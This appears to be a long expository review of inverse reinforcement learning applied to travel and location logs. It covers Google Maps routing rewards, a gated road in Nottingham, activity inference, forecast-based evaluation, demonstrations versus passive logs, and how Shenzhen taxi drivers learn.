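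In the tests, a horizon of ten gave the most accurate routes and trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that this is because people plan in the same way, weighing all the nearby options and approximating the rest. The evidence for this is thin. With the simplest reward function, the two methods differed by only 0.3 of a percentage point. Maximum entropy also had trouble during training when rewards came close to zero, because of the runaway sums over endless loops that Ziebart and colleagues had noticed. RHIP with a limited horizon cannot have this problem, so its small lead may come from smoother training rather than a more accurate model of how people plan.

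The reward function mattered much more than the algorithm. The table shows exact-match rates for the nine test areas.

| Method | What the reward function contains | Cars | Two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | Travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Hand-tuned | Travel time and manual penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Maximum entropy | Weighted road features | 45.2% | 49.1% |
| RHIP | Weighted road features | 45.5% | 49.4% |
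| RHIP | A neural network | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| RHIP | A separate number for every move | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Maximum entropy | A neural network and the separate numbers | 50.1% | 54.9% |
| RHIP | A neural network and the separate numbers | 50.3% | 55.6% |

For cars, the full model beats the hand-tuned method by 7.6 points. Replacing maximum entropy with RHIP accounts for 0.2 of those points. Barnes and colleagues call RHIP's 0.2-point lead statistically significant, but they used a p-value threshold of .122 instead of the usual .05. The p-values were .051 for cars and .122 for two-wheelers. They note that their calculation is conservative because both methods were tested on the same trips. On the overlap measure, RHIP had no significant lead. Its practical advantage is speed, which matters when training the global model takes the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

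The largest improvement came from giving every permitted move between road segments its own adjustable number. These numbers make up nearly all of the model's 360 million parameters, and they are hard to interpret as preferences. A weight on unpaved roads describes a preference that could also apply in another city, but the number for one turn in Cairo only shows that drivers take that turn more or less often than its features would suggest. A road that opens next year would have no such number. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and the training procedure narrows them down by pushing these numbers towards zero unless the trips justify them. This selects the reward function with the fewest corrections, which may not be the true one.

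### The gate in Nottingham

One of those numbers belongs to a short stretch of road in Nottingham with a large gate across it. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, explains that Google's systems had marked the stretch as private property because of the gate, so the app sent drivers on a detour along a narrow road. But the gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through. The model accounted for these trips by assigning the gated stretch a large positive reward, and the app began to recommend it.

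People in Nottingham presumably wanted an ordinary short route, and the map was wrong about where they could go. Taken literally, that reward would instead mean that they enjoy driving past the gate. In terms of Tran, Bui and Mai's four layers, the error was in the environment, but the model corrected for it in the objective because it could change nothing else.

Barnes and colleagues give two more examples. In Spokane, Washington, the map showed a road as open to cars although plastic posts blocked it, and the model learned a large negative reward for it. In Syracuse, New York, the model learned a large positive reward for another gated road, though its gate is sometimes closed. The researchers found these places by looking for the largest per-move rewards in each region, so in the cases they show, the strongest apparent preferences came from mistakes in the map.

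This hardly matters for recommending routes, and the result in Nottingham was better directions. It matters when conditions change or someone uses the rewards for another purpose. If the owner locked the gate, the model would keep sending drivers to it until new trips changed the reward. If a planner used the rewards to decide which roads residents value, the gated stretch would rank near the top. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that even after careful data cleaning, their policy will learn some rewards "which do not reflect users' true latent preferences".

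### From routes to whole days

Analyses of route logs treat the destination as given. Some researchers have also tried to infer people's other daily choices, including when they go to work, how long they stay and whether they shop on the way home.

In an early attempt, *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues used the American Time Use Survey, in which people report what they did during one day. They sorted the activities of 12,248 people into 18 broad classes and measured each model by how many bits it needs to describe a day, where fewer bits mean better predictions. Guessing every activity at random needs 1,201 bits. A simple model that looks only at the current activity needs 122.6, and a maximum entropy model with age, gender and time of day needs 118.3. The simple model does almost as well because people mostly carry on with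 what they were doing, which leaves little room for the score to show whether an account of people's goals is right.

In *Analyzing sequential activity and travel decisions with interpretable deep inverse reinforcement learning*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) set up the problem in more detail, using data from a travel survey in Singapore. They divide the day into short intervals, for example 15 minutes each. The state consists of the time, the current activity, how long it has lasted, how many activities the person has done that day and how long ago they left home. The action is the next activity, and a person has to travel before starting a new one. The reward also depends on characteristics such as income, age and gender.

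Liang and colleagues fit the reward by training two neural networks against each other. A generator produces artificial days, and a discriminator learns to distinguish them from real ones. As the generator improves, it becomes an estimate of people's policy, while the discriminator provides an estimate of the reward. Neither network can be interpreted directly, so the researchers train a simpler model to imitate the generator and use it to see which factors drive the choices. They also add up the estimated rewards of whole sequences of activities to compare how much different people gain from them.

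The last step assumes a lot, because none of the five features in the state describes other people's timetables. A parent who stops at a school at 8:20 every morning would seem to gain something from stopping there at that time, even though the school set it. Tran and colleagues add that a simpler model can imitate the generator faithfully without showing for certain what the people themselves value.

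Phone signals cover more people and more days than a survey, but in much less detail. Song and colleagues (2024) inferred daily activities from mobile network records. Liang and colleagues explain that this method matches how often people are in each state, rather than matching their actions. According to Tran and colleagues, the study tested how well the method recovers rewards and how well it transfers between settings, but the signals gave only a coarse idea of what people were doing. For instance, if a school and an office are close together, the records may not show that someone stopped at one on the way to the other.

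Newer work combines sources so that one fills the gaps in another. A 2026 study by Vo and colleagues, described in a review by Tran and colleagues, merged surveys with transit smart-card records in two cities. It reconstructed how many people used each means of transport at each time of day, and the totals agreed with data the researchers had set aside. But totals can agree even if the model is wrong about who travels and why. Also in 2026, Mo and colleagues used language models to predict how people would travel and for what purpose. The predictions were competitive when there were few labelled examples, but their advantage shrank as the number of examples grew.

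### The limits of held-out trips

All these studies evaluate their models mainly by how well they predict behaviour from the same source as the training data. In the Pittsburgh study, the same 25 drivers produced the training and test trips. Tran and colleagues consider this kind of split inadequate for many purposes because the same travellers, destinations and nearby roads appear in both sets. Google's split by date is stricter, but both sets came from the same two weeks. The gate in Nottingham was presumably open throughout, so the test trips would have confirmed the reward assigned to it.

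Steinhardt and Evans's example of the person who does 99 days of boring work for a goal on day 100 shows how far this can go. Suppose one model holds that the person likes boring work, and gives each day of it a probability of 99 per cent. A second model knows about the goal and predicts day 100 with certainty, but it expects the person to take more days off and gives each working day only 94 per cent. Over the 100 days, the probabilities multiply to:

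Likes boring work: 0.99⁹⁹ × 0.01 ≈ 0.0037

Works towards a goal: 0.94⁹⁹ × 1 ≈ 0.0022

The false model comes out ahead by about 1.7 to 1, even though the log includes the one day when it was badly wrong. Its lead would be larger if the test covered only some of the first 99 days.

Suppose a short cut becomes available when the person starts on a similar goal. Steinhardt and Evans point out that the false model predicts more boring work. If the false model gives the short cut a probability of 1 per cent, the second model gives it 90 per cent, and the person takes it, that choice favours the second model by 90 to 1, far more than the log favoured the false one. Steinhardt and Evans suggest identifying the predictions most closely tied to the person's goals and concentrating on getting those right, but identifying them requires some idea of what the goals are.

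Researchers can make the test harder by using destinations or places that were not in the training data. According to Tran and colleagues, Zhao and Liang (2023) left some destinations out of the training data in a study of Shanghai taxis, then predicted routes to them. Barnes and colleagues trained models in five places and tested each one in the other four. The Barcelona model was 9.1 per cent less accurate in Syracuse than the model trained there, while the Nottingham and Strasbourg models did slightly better in Barcelona than Barcelona's own. Barnes and colleagues read the losses as a sign that preferences differ by region, but differences in road layout, traffic or map quality could produce the same pattern.

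Researchers can also simulate drivers with known rewards and check whether the method recovers those rewards. This can expose a method that fails even under ideal conditions. But if the simulated drivers choose by the same rule that the method assumes, success is weak evidence that the method works for real people, who may choose differently.

### Forecasts of a real change

A stronger check is to fit the model before something changes, then compare its forecast with what people do afterwards, without refitting it. In the earlier toll example, drivers split evenly between a $2 toll road and a free road that takes ten minutes longer, which implied that 73 per cent would pay if the toll fell to $1. The even split could also arise if, for example, half of the drivers have never heard of the toll road and the other half would pay much more than $2, in which case the share would stay at 50 per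 cent after the cut. No number of trips at the old toll could distinguish these explanations, but a hundred trips after the cut probably could, since sampling error on a share of 73 per cent would be about nine points either way.

Such a test covers only the part of the reward function that the change affects. A toll study could not have distinguished between the two sets of scores for the halves of the toll road, but opening a new road to the midpoint would have. Also, if a lower toll attracts drivers, the toll road slows down, and a forecast that ignores this may fail even if it is based on the drivers' true preferences.

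Few studies of location logs have undergone this kind of test. Tran and colleagues tabulate twelve studies of learned travel behaviour and credit none with predicting the response to an actual toll, closure or new service. Google did try its model in live A/B experiments, which give some users the new version of a product and others the old one. Barnes reports "intuitive wins" for users but no figures. Even with figures, the experiments would show whether the new routes serve people better, not whether the rewards describe what people want. Outsiders cannot repeat the study because Google's privacy obligations prevent it from releasing the trip data.

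The best-known success came from surveys, before such logs existed. In the early 1970s the San Francisco area was building a railway, Bay Area Rapid Transit (BART), and Daniel McFadden wanted to forecast how many people would use it. As he recounts in ACCESS (2002), a transport magazine, his team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, then surveyed the same people again in 1975, when the trains were running. Nobody had yet commuted by BART when the team made its forecast, so it based the forecast on how people chose among the existing ways to travel.

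| Journeys to work | Forecast | Actual | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% | +0.1 |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% | +2.7 |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% | +1.2 |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% | −4.1 |

Officials had forecast that BART would carry about 15 per cent of journeys to work. McFadden writes that their forecast rested loosely on a gravity model, which estimates the traffic between two areas from their size and the distance between them. Under the motto "Zones don't travel; people travel," his team modelled the choices of individual travellers instead.

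The forecast for BART was almost exact, but partly by luck. The same model overestimated bus travel by more than a fifth and put driving alone four points too low. The table also compares only totals, which a model could get right while being wrong about which commuters would switch. Still, the model had to predict the use of a service that did not exist when the team collected its data, which predicting held-out trips never requires.

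McFadden's success has proved hard to repeat. According to a comment in ACCESS, few later forecasts for new rail systems came close to actual ridership, although his methods were freely available. BART's own planners had expected 258,500 riders in 1975, but the actual number was 131,400. The comment questions both the methods and the motives behind such optimistic projections. The later failures are therefore not clear evidence against choice models, because some of the forecasters may not have used them and some may have wanted a large number.

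## What does a deliberate demonstration tell us that a log does not?

Before fitting a model to a travel log, an analyst has to decide where each trip began and ended and what it was for. A demonstrator settles those questions in advance. When a driving instructor shows a pupil the way to the test centre, the pupil knows the destination and when the lesson starts and stops. The pupil can also assume that the instructor is concentrating and wants the route to be easy to follow. An analyst who has only the instructor's phone record from that afternoon doesn't know any of these things.

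| What a demonstration supplies | What the analyst of a log has to guess | An error that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| A named task | What the person was trying to do | A drive to get a baby to sleep looks like a very inefficient trip to the shops |
| A start and an end | Where one goal stops and the next begins | A school run looks like a detour on the way to work |
| A person who is trying | How much attention the person paid | A missed turn looks like a preference for the longer road |
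| Often, a wish to be understood | Whether the person chose the route partly for an observer | An ordinary choice looks like a signal |

Attention matters even for the simplest estimate. In the earlier example, 73 of 100 trips used the road that was five minutes faster, which gave a weight of −0.2 per minute. Suppose that a driver always takes the faster road when concentrating and otherwise picks at random. Concentrating on 46 mornings out of 100 would produce the same split. If roadworks then made the slower road 20 minutes slower, the fitted model would predict 98 per cent of trips on the faster road, but this driver would stay at 73 per cent. (Trying is also different from being skilled, since a learner can concentrate hard and still choose badly.)

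Demonstrations are imperfect records too. *How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) compares three ways for people to teach a robot arm: guiding it by hand, steering it with a joystick and making hand gestures. According to the paper, the choice of method strongly shapes the demonstration. A robot could therefore learn quirks of the joystick along with the task.

### Where one goal stops and the next begins

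Researchers define a stop in a location log in very different ways. *Mobility-Embedded POIs* (2026), a study of how people use places, counts a stop when someone stays within 100 metres for at least five minutes. *IBAD* (2026), which looks for unusual behaviour in movement records, counts one only after 30 minutes within 200 metres. A parent who waits ten minutes at the school gate has made a stop by the first definition but not by the second.

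Researchers often choose the limit to suit what they want to study. *The Effect of Limited Mobility on the Experienced Segregation of Foreign-born Minorities* (2024) uses a minimum of 15 minutes, on the grounds that people are unlikely to interact with others during a very short stay. That makes sense for a study of segregation, but the same minimum would miss a quick school drop-off.

The software used to identify stays in a log also matters. *Revealing Process Structure in Urban Mobility Networks* (2026) compares three programs on the same 43.5 million call and text records from 129,032 people in and around Lisbon. The programs found 18.9 million, 4.9 million and 2.9 million stays, or between 22 and 146 per person. Different settings may explain part of the gap, and call records are sparser than GPS. Even so, an analyst who treated each stay as a completed goal would start from a very different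 list of goals depending on the program.

Two people doing the same thing can also look different in a log. *Garden city* (2024) describes a simulation of two people roaming a park. The standard method found one stop for the slower walker and several for the faster one, whose phone was less accurate.

Researchers have to ask travellers about their trips to find out how often methods for detecting trip ends in GPS logs are right. Du and Aultman-Hall (2007), in *Increasing the accuracy of trip rate information from passive multi-day GPS travel*, compared 12 ten-day GPS records with the participants' trip diaries. The best of three methods correctly identified 94 per cent of trip ends, using the time spent standing still, changes of direction and distance from the road network. The researchers developed and compared the methods on the same 12 records, so the figure could be lower for other drivers.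 They note that brief stops to drop off a passenger are hard to distinguish from stops at traffic lights or in congestion, so school runs are among the harder cases.

Goals can also overlap, and then no time limit can separate them. Jones and Klinkner (2008), in *Beyond the Session Timeout*, studied three days of web searches by each of 312 Yahoo users. Annotators judged what the user wanted from each search. They grouped the searches into goals, such as finding a body shop, and the goals into broader missions, such as getting a car repaired. One user searched for a body shop, then car batteries, then a body shop again, then batteries again. In all, 17 per cent of missions were interleaved with others or resumed later.

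Websites commonly assume that a task ends after 30 minutes without activity. This rule would have split 15 per cent of the goals. It correctly judged whether the goal had changed in 66.5 per cent of the gaps between searches, compared with 54.2 per cent for always guessing that it had not. A five-minute limit reached 71.2 per cent. Programs that also used the content of the searches reached 92 per cent, which suggests that a log of words contains more clues about goals than a log of positions. However, the annotators who labelled the goals were also guessing, and Jones and Klinkner had not yet compared those labels with what the users themselves would have said.

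Another approach is to estimate the goals and the boundaries together. Standard IRL assumes one fixed reward function, so if a person pursues two goals in turn, the estimate mixes them. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, give each goal its own reward function and train a small neural network to estimate from the history which goal is active:

P(goal k now) ∝ (weight of goal k given the history) × P(action | state, goal k)

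Suppose a morning drive so far suggests a 0.7 probability that the driver is heading for the school and 0.3 for the office. The driver then takes a turn that 90 per cent of school-bound drivers would take but only 10 per cent of office-bound ones. Multiplying each probability by the matching percentage gives 0.63 for the school and 0.03 for the office, so the probability of the school rises to 0.63/0.66, or about 95 per cent. The program alternates between estimating these probabilities and refitting each reward function to the steps that probably belong to it.

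Sheng and colleagues applied the method to records of ten thirsty mice that moved freely through a dark maze for seven hours. It found three goals, which the researchers identified as seeking water, going home and exploring, and the boundaries between them lined up with the mice's visits to the water and the entrance. The researchers chose the number three themselves because the maze offered two obvious aims, allowing more goals improved the predictions only slightly, and an earlier study had used three. There is no comparable way to count the goals in a person's week. When people demonstrated tasks by steering a robot arm, the method also split their demonstrations into approaching, grasping, carrying and idling, so even a demonstration with a named task can contain smaller goals that nobody labelled.

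### Showing and doing

A demonstrator who wants to be understood may behave differently from someone who just wants to finish the task. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Showing versus doing* by having people move around a grid on a screen. They told one group where the reward was and paid them for reaching it. They told another group to show a partner where it was, and promised a bonus based on how well the partner then did.

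The group that was teaching preferred routes that made the destination clear early on, even though arriving at the reward already revealed its location. For two of the three possible locations, the researchers counted how often people approached from the clearer side. On average, teachers did so on 1.82 of 3 trials and the others on 1.05. At the third location, the researchers' model predicted no difference between the groups, but teachers took more swerving paths, perhaps to point more directly at the goal.

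In another experiment, the grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles. Each colour was either safe or carried a two-point penalty, which gives eight possible reward functions. The participants knew which colours were safe, but the teachers' partners would have to learn this by watching. People who were only doing the task took efficient routes to the goal. Teachers went out of their way to step on different safe colours and sometimes walked back and forth over them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others.

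An efficient route shows an observer little about the areas it doesn't cross. If someone walks straight to the goal over white tiles, the observer can't tell whether the purple tiles are dangerous or just out of the way. Logs have the same gap, because most trips cover only the ground between the person and the destination.

Ho and colleagues gave the paths to a standard IRL program, which recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teachers' paths than from the other group's. The conditions were favourable, since stepping on safe tiles lost no points and teachers earned as many points as the other group. Drivers would use extra time and fuel on such loops. The researchers also prevented the program from giving any tile except the goal a positive reward, so it could infer from a loop over orange tiles that orange was safe, but not that the person enjoyed orange. With a more flexible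 reward function, like the one that learned to favour the gate in Nottingham, the program might have inferred that they did.

People learned more from teachers too. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) showed new participants 464 paths from what appears to be the same experiment and asked which colours were safe. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high for a teacher's path as for the path of someone simply doing the task. Telling participants that the person had been communicating multiplied the odds by only a further 1.14 or so. Most of the benefit came from what the teachers did, so an analyst could not recover it by interpreting ordinary behaviour more cleverly.

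### A model of the teacher

Ho and colleagues' model of teaching begins with an observer who expects no teaching. This observer assumes that people follow the softmax choice rule, and uses Bayes' rule to work out the probability of each reward function R:

P(R | path) = P(path | R) × P(R) / Σ P(path | R′) × P(R′)

where the sum covers every reward function R′ that the observer considers possible. The teacher anticipates this inference and favours paths that lead the observer to the right answer:

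P(teacher takes path | R) ∝ P(R | path)^α

The number α measures how strongly the teacher favours clear paths. When α is 1, the teacher chooses each path in proportion to the probability that the observer would give to the truth after seeing it. When α is very large, the teacher almost always chooses the clearest path.

Suppose that a walker is heading for A, B or C, and that all three are equally likely. The left path leads to A, the right path leads to B, and the middle path leads to all three. Someone who is not teaching and is heading for A takes the left or the middle path with equal probability, and someone heading for B does the same with the right and the middle. Someone heading for C has to take the middle. If a log shows a walker on the middle path, then

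P(C | middle) = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 0.50

and A and B have a probability of 0.25 each.

A teacher heading for A knows that the left path would make the observer certain, whereas the middle path would give A a probability of only 0.25. With α at 1, the teacher chooses between them in the ratio 1 to 0.25, which means going left with probability 0.8 and taking the middle path with probability 0.2. A teacher heading for B behaves the same way on the other side. An observer who assumes teaching therefore calculates

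P(C | middle) = 1 / (0.2 + 0.2 + 1) = 0.71

This observer reasons that a walker heading for A would probably have gone left to make that clear. The conclusion is correct if the walker is teaching, but too confident for a person in a log, who had no observer in mind. This overconfidence matters more when the behaviour is repeated. If the walker makes the same trip on three days and takes the middle path each time, the probability of C should be 0.80, but the observer who assumes teaching puts it at 0.98.

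### Which wrong assumption costs more

Some researchers want robots to assume that people are teaching them. Fisac, Gates and colleagues argue in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) that people already draw stronger and faster inferences by making this assumption about each other, and that robots could do the same. *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports that this kind of reasoning was critical for resolving ambiguity between artificial teachers and learners when the teacher gave only a few demonstrations.

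Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked what happens when the robot is wrong about this. They proved that the outcomes always fall in the following order, apart from ties, as long as the person and the robot share the same payoff:

1. The person is teaching, and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The person is teaching, and the robot assumes ordinary behaviour.
3. The person is behaving ordinarily, and the robot assumes ordinary behaviour.
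4. The person is behaving ordinarily, and the robot assumes teaching.

The proof has three steps. First, a robot that correctly assumes it is being taught responds to a teacher at least as well as any other robot would. Second, teaching is defined so that a robot expecting ordinary behaviour does at least as well with a teacher as with someone behaving ordinarily. Third, when people do behave ordinarily, the robot that expects this does at least as well as a robot with any other assumption.

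Suppose a helper tries to meet the walker at the destination. The helper scores 1 point for going to the right place, loses points for going to the wrong one, and scores 0 for staying put. A walker on the left or right path is easy to meet. If the walker takes the middle path, a helper who gives C a probability of 0.50 stays put under both penalties below, and one who gives it 0.71 goes to C.

| Walker | Helper assumes | Average score if a mistake costs 2 | Average score if a mistake costs 1.25 |
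|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Teaching | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Teaching | Ordinary behaviour | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary behaviour | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary | Teaching | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Both columns follow Milli and Dragan's order. They conclude that assuming ordinary behaviour is safer, but their proof compares total scores, which are higher with a teacher whatever the helper assumes. The loss from a wrong assumption is how much more the helper would have scored with the same walker if it had assumed correctly. When the penalty for a mistake is 2, wrongly assuming teaching loses 0.33 and wrongly assuming ordinary behaviour loses only 0.07. When the penalty is 1.25, wrongly assuming teaching loses 0.08 and wrongly assuming ordinary behaviour loses 0.17, so a helper who thought both kinds of walker equally common should assume teaching. In most logs hardly anyone is teaching, so the helper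 should assume ordinary behaviour.

Milli and Dragan also tested the two assumptions on the paths from Ho and colleagues' coloured-tile experiment. As expected, a program that wrongly assumed people were teaching did worse than one that wrongly assumed they were just doing the task. More surprisingly, even when people were teaching, the program that assumed they were just doing the task was slightly more accurate than the one that assumed teaching, although the difference was not statistically significant.

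One reason may be that people asked to teach do not always do so. The model of ordinary behaviour was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of the teachers. In simulations with this mixture, the program that assumed teaching fell to 90 per cent accuracy but was still more accurate than the one that assumed ordinary behaviour. Milli and Dragan infer that real teachers also depart from the model in other, unidentified ways. These results come from about 60 people and one small grid.

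An obvious remedy is a better model of the teachers. Milli and Dragan tried one that mixed teaching with ordinary behaviour. It predicted the teachers' moves much better, but the program's inferences about the rewards did not improve. They then constructed an example in which a model that predicts behaviour better is worse at inferring goals. Translated into walks, it has two goals and nine trips:

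| Goal | Left path | Middle path | Right path |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (3 trips) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B (6 trips) | 0 | 2 | 4 |

In an accurate model, a third of the people heading for each goal take the middle path. In a false model, two thirds of those heading for B take it. The recorded paths are four times as probable under the accurate model. But suppose the observer starts by treating A and B as equally likely, then sees a walker on the middle path. Under the accurate model, the odds between the two goals stay even. Under the false one, they become 2 to 1 for B, which matches the three trips on that path.

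The false model is better at inferring goals here because its error cancels another. The observer did not know that B was twice as common as A. If the observer had known, the accurate model would have been better at inferring goals as well. An analyst of a log rarely knows how common each goal is, so such errors could easily go unnoticed.

### The case for behaviour without an audience

A demonstration contains only what someone chose to show. A driving instructor takes the textbook route to the test centre but may cut through a housing estate on the way home, and we can learn more from the drive home about how the instructor weighs time against other people's peace and quiet. Jones and Klinkner see the fact that search logs record people "without any intervention" as a strength, and they recommend using the logs alongside laboratory and field studies.

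An audience can change behaviour in different ways, depending on what the person wants from it. Milli and Dragan model a teacher as maximising

reward + κ × (increase in the observer's belief in the true reward function)

where κ is the importance of teaching, and a person with κ at zero behaves as if alone. Someone driving under the eye of an employer or an insurer may care more about making a good impression than about being accurately understood. In that case, the extra term would reward whatever looks good.

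Suppose that cutting through the estate saves a driver five minutes, worth 1 unit at the earlier rate of 0.2 units a minute. When nobody is watching, the driver takes the short cut on 73 per cent of trips. If being seen there causes embarrassment equivalent to losing 1.5 units, the figure falls to 38 per cent when someone is watching. An analyst who saw only the watched trips, and did not know they were watched, would conclude that the driver dislikes the estate enough to drive seven and a half extra minutes to avoid it. The analyst would then wrongly predict that the driver also takes the short cut on only 38 per cent of unwatched trips.

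There is little evidence on how much being watched changes everyday travel. Ho and colleagues' experiments address a similar question, but their teachers had both an audience and a financial reason to inform it, so the results can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of being paid to teach. The payment also rewarded honesty, since a misleading path would have lowered the partner's score. A more direct test would record the same drivers on the same roads before and after reminding them that someone will look at their trips.

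People sometimes know that researchers will see their logs. The Pittsburgh taxi drivers used GPS recorders for a study, and Du and Aultman-Hall's participants also wrote down each trip in a diary. The researchers could use the diaries to learn where trips began and ended without asking anyone to act out a route, but keeping a diary also reminded participants every day that someone was interested in where they went.

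## How do non-experts differ from experts?

Suppose a commuter takes a 25-minute road on 40 mornings out of 100, although another road takes 20 minutes. An expert at getting to work quickly would take the slower road less often. An ordinary driver may differ from that expert in at least four ways, and each one changes what we can infer about the driver's preferences from the 40 slow trips.

| Difference from an expert | Why the slow road is in the log | What more data would do |
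|---|---|---|
| More random error | The driver sometimes misses the turn for the fast road | Show the misses more clearly as a minority |
| Systematic error that others share | An out-of-date sign sends everyone the slow way | Make the error look more like a preference |
| Still learning | The driver has just moved house and is trying both roads | Show that early and late trips disagree |
| A different goal | The driver likes the view from the slow road | Measure the taste for the view more precisely |

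The noise in the softmax choice rule can represent a missed turn, but it does not represent the error involving the sign or the newcomer's experiments well, because those follow a pattern. The driver who likes the view may not be making an error.

### What a taxi driver is an expert at

Many location studies use taxi drivers because they are the closest thing to experts in a city's logs. *The impact of complexity in the built environment on vehicular routing behavior* (2024), based on more than 2 million taxi trips in Beijing, gives two reasons for trusting their routes. Taxi drivers know the alternative routes and the traffic better than the public, and they have a stronger motive to use that knowledge because they drive for profit.

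The profit motive also makes them a poor model for everyone else. Pan, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *DHPA*, a study of taxis in Shenzhen, put the fare at 2.4 yuan for each kilometre after the first two and the fuel at 0.5 yuan. An extra kilometre with a passenger on board therefore brings in 1.9 yuan. If a detour adds three kilometres and five minutes, the driver gains 5.70 yuan, whereas five minutes of ordinary work at 45 yuan an hour would bring in only 3.75. The detour pays the driver, but a commuter who copied it would waste both time and fuel. (The Shenzhen data do not show how often drivers actually take such detours.)

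A taxi driver without a passenger is also looking for one, so the driver may head for a crowded station that a commuter would rather avoid. A tourist may want to cross the old town slowly, which neither the taxi driver nor the commuter would choose to do. A reward function fitted to taxi drivers' behaviour could describe them perfectly and still produce bad directions for the commuter and the tourist.

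### How often ordinary drivers miss the fastest route

Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, tracked residents of the Minneapolis–St. Paul area by GPS for eight to thirteen weeks and found that most did not choose the shortest path. Lima and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding individual routing behaviour*, examined about 92,000 private car trips over 18 months. They found that drivers tended to have a favourite route for each frequent journey, and that a significant share of the routes were not optimal. Similarly, in a study of 102 drivers that Ziebart and colleagues cited, 35 per cent of trips followed the fastest route.

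Not all the other trips were mistakes. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019) describes a web survey in which drivers considered speed more than any other factor. But when the same drivers saw a prototype navigation screen and had to choose a route home from work, 49.1 per cent chose the fuel-efficient one. At the $12 an hour calculated earlier, five minutes are worth $1, so a road that takes five minutes longer is the better choice if it saves more than $1 of fuel.

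*Scalable Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Trajectory Segmentation and Driving Preference Mining* (2020) lists other reasons for leaving the supposedly optimal route. Travel times are uncertain, drivers may weigh several criteria at once, and they sometimes change their destination on the way. GPS records rarely show which reason applies. *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* points out that several of the studies that found such deviations lacked data on which route the driver intended to take, or whether the driver was following a navigation system at first. The share of trips that miss the fastest route is therefore a good test of the theory that people minimise travel time, but a poor measure of drivers' skill.

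### Taxi drivers who are still learning

Skill is easier to measure when the goal is money. In Shenzhen, the best taxi drivers earned three to four times as much per hour as the worst. According to Pan and colleagues, drivers who started in March 2014 had raised their hourly earnings by up to 100 per cent two years later, while the average for all drivers stayed about the same. *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, an earlier version of the study by Pan, Li and colleagues, reports a rise of up to 25 per cent in six months for drivers who started in July 2016. Some of these gains may reflect low earners quitting, but the drivers who stayed probably also learned where to find passengers.

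To find out what the drivers learned, Pan and colleagues applied IRL to the positions of 17,877 taxis, recorded about every 40 seconds. They divided the city into 1,158 squares and the day into five-minute intervals, which gives roughly 330,000 states. At each step, a driver could stay in the same square or move to one of the eight around it. The reward was a weighted sum of ten features.

Four of these features, called profile features, describe the driver's circumstances: how often they visit a place, how far it is from their home, the time since their usual shift started, and the time until it ends. The other six, called habit features, describe ways of working: the number of passengers who get into taxis in a place, the average length and duration of their trips, the traffic, and the distances to the railway station and the airport.

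The researchers fitted separate weights for each driver and month using relative entropy IRL. Like the maximum-entropy method, it fits weights to reproduce the average feature counts in the log. But it estimates the model's averages by reweighting a sample of recorded journeys, instead of calculating them over every possible journey. The researchers therefore did not have to work out the chance of finding a passenger in each of the 330,000 states, or where that passenger would want to go.

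They then compared the weights for July 2016 with those for later months in three groups of 200 drivers.

| Group's name in the study | Hourly earnings, July to December | Weights on habit features | Weights on profile features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improving | Rose the most | Passenger numbers and traffic changed by November | No significant change |
| Stabilized | Hardly changed | No significant change | No significant change |
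| Exploring | Fell the most | Most changed, often back and forth | One or two changed in November and December |

Among the self-improving drivers, 62 per cent came to give less weight to passenger numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that busy areas are also congested, so each trip takes longer. But one driver in this group, whom they call John, instead moved towards the busy areas in the morning rush hour, and his earnings rose from 41.84 to 52.24 yuan an hour.

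The data don't fully support the groups' names. The researchers defined "exploring" drivers only by their falling earnings, so a driver who earned less after starting to work near a sick parent's home would count as one. All three groups came from the 2,151 drivers who were among the 3,000 best earners in both July and December, so the study compares successful drivers with one another. The researchers chose high earners because IRL assumes that people have settled on a way of choosing, but this assumption is least plausible for the drivers who were changing most.

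It is also doubtful that the changes were changes in preference. A driver who discovers that crowded streets waste time probably still wants a good income and has found a better way to get it. In Tran and colleagues' four layers, this change in knowledge belongs to the choice mechanism. But the model doesn't represent knowledge separately, so it records the discovery as a new taste for quiet streets.

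In a second study, *Is Reinforcement Learning the Choice of Human Learners?*, Pan, Huang and colleagues (2020) examined the learning itself. They asked whether drivers shift towards choices that have paid well. For each square and direction, they calculated

advantage = average earnings after leaving in that direction − average earnings after leaving the square in any direction

Suppose a driver earns 45 yuan an hour on average after leaving a certain square, but 54 after leaving it to the north. Going north then has an advantage of 9 yuan an hour. If the driver goes north 30 per cent of the time in one three-week period and 40 per cent in the next, the driver has shifted towards the more profitable direction. Reinforcement learning programs adjust their behaviour in this way.

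The researchers used statistical trend tests to group the drivers by whether their weekly earnings rose, fell or stayed stable over six months. For drivers with rising earnings, the rank correlation between a choice's advantage and the later change in its use was 0.39. (A correlation of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.) For drivers with falling earnings it was −0.32, so they tended to move away from choices that had paid better. For stable drivers it was 0.03.

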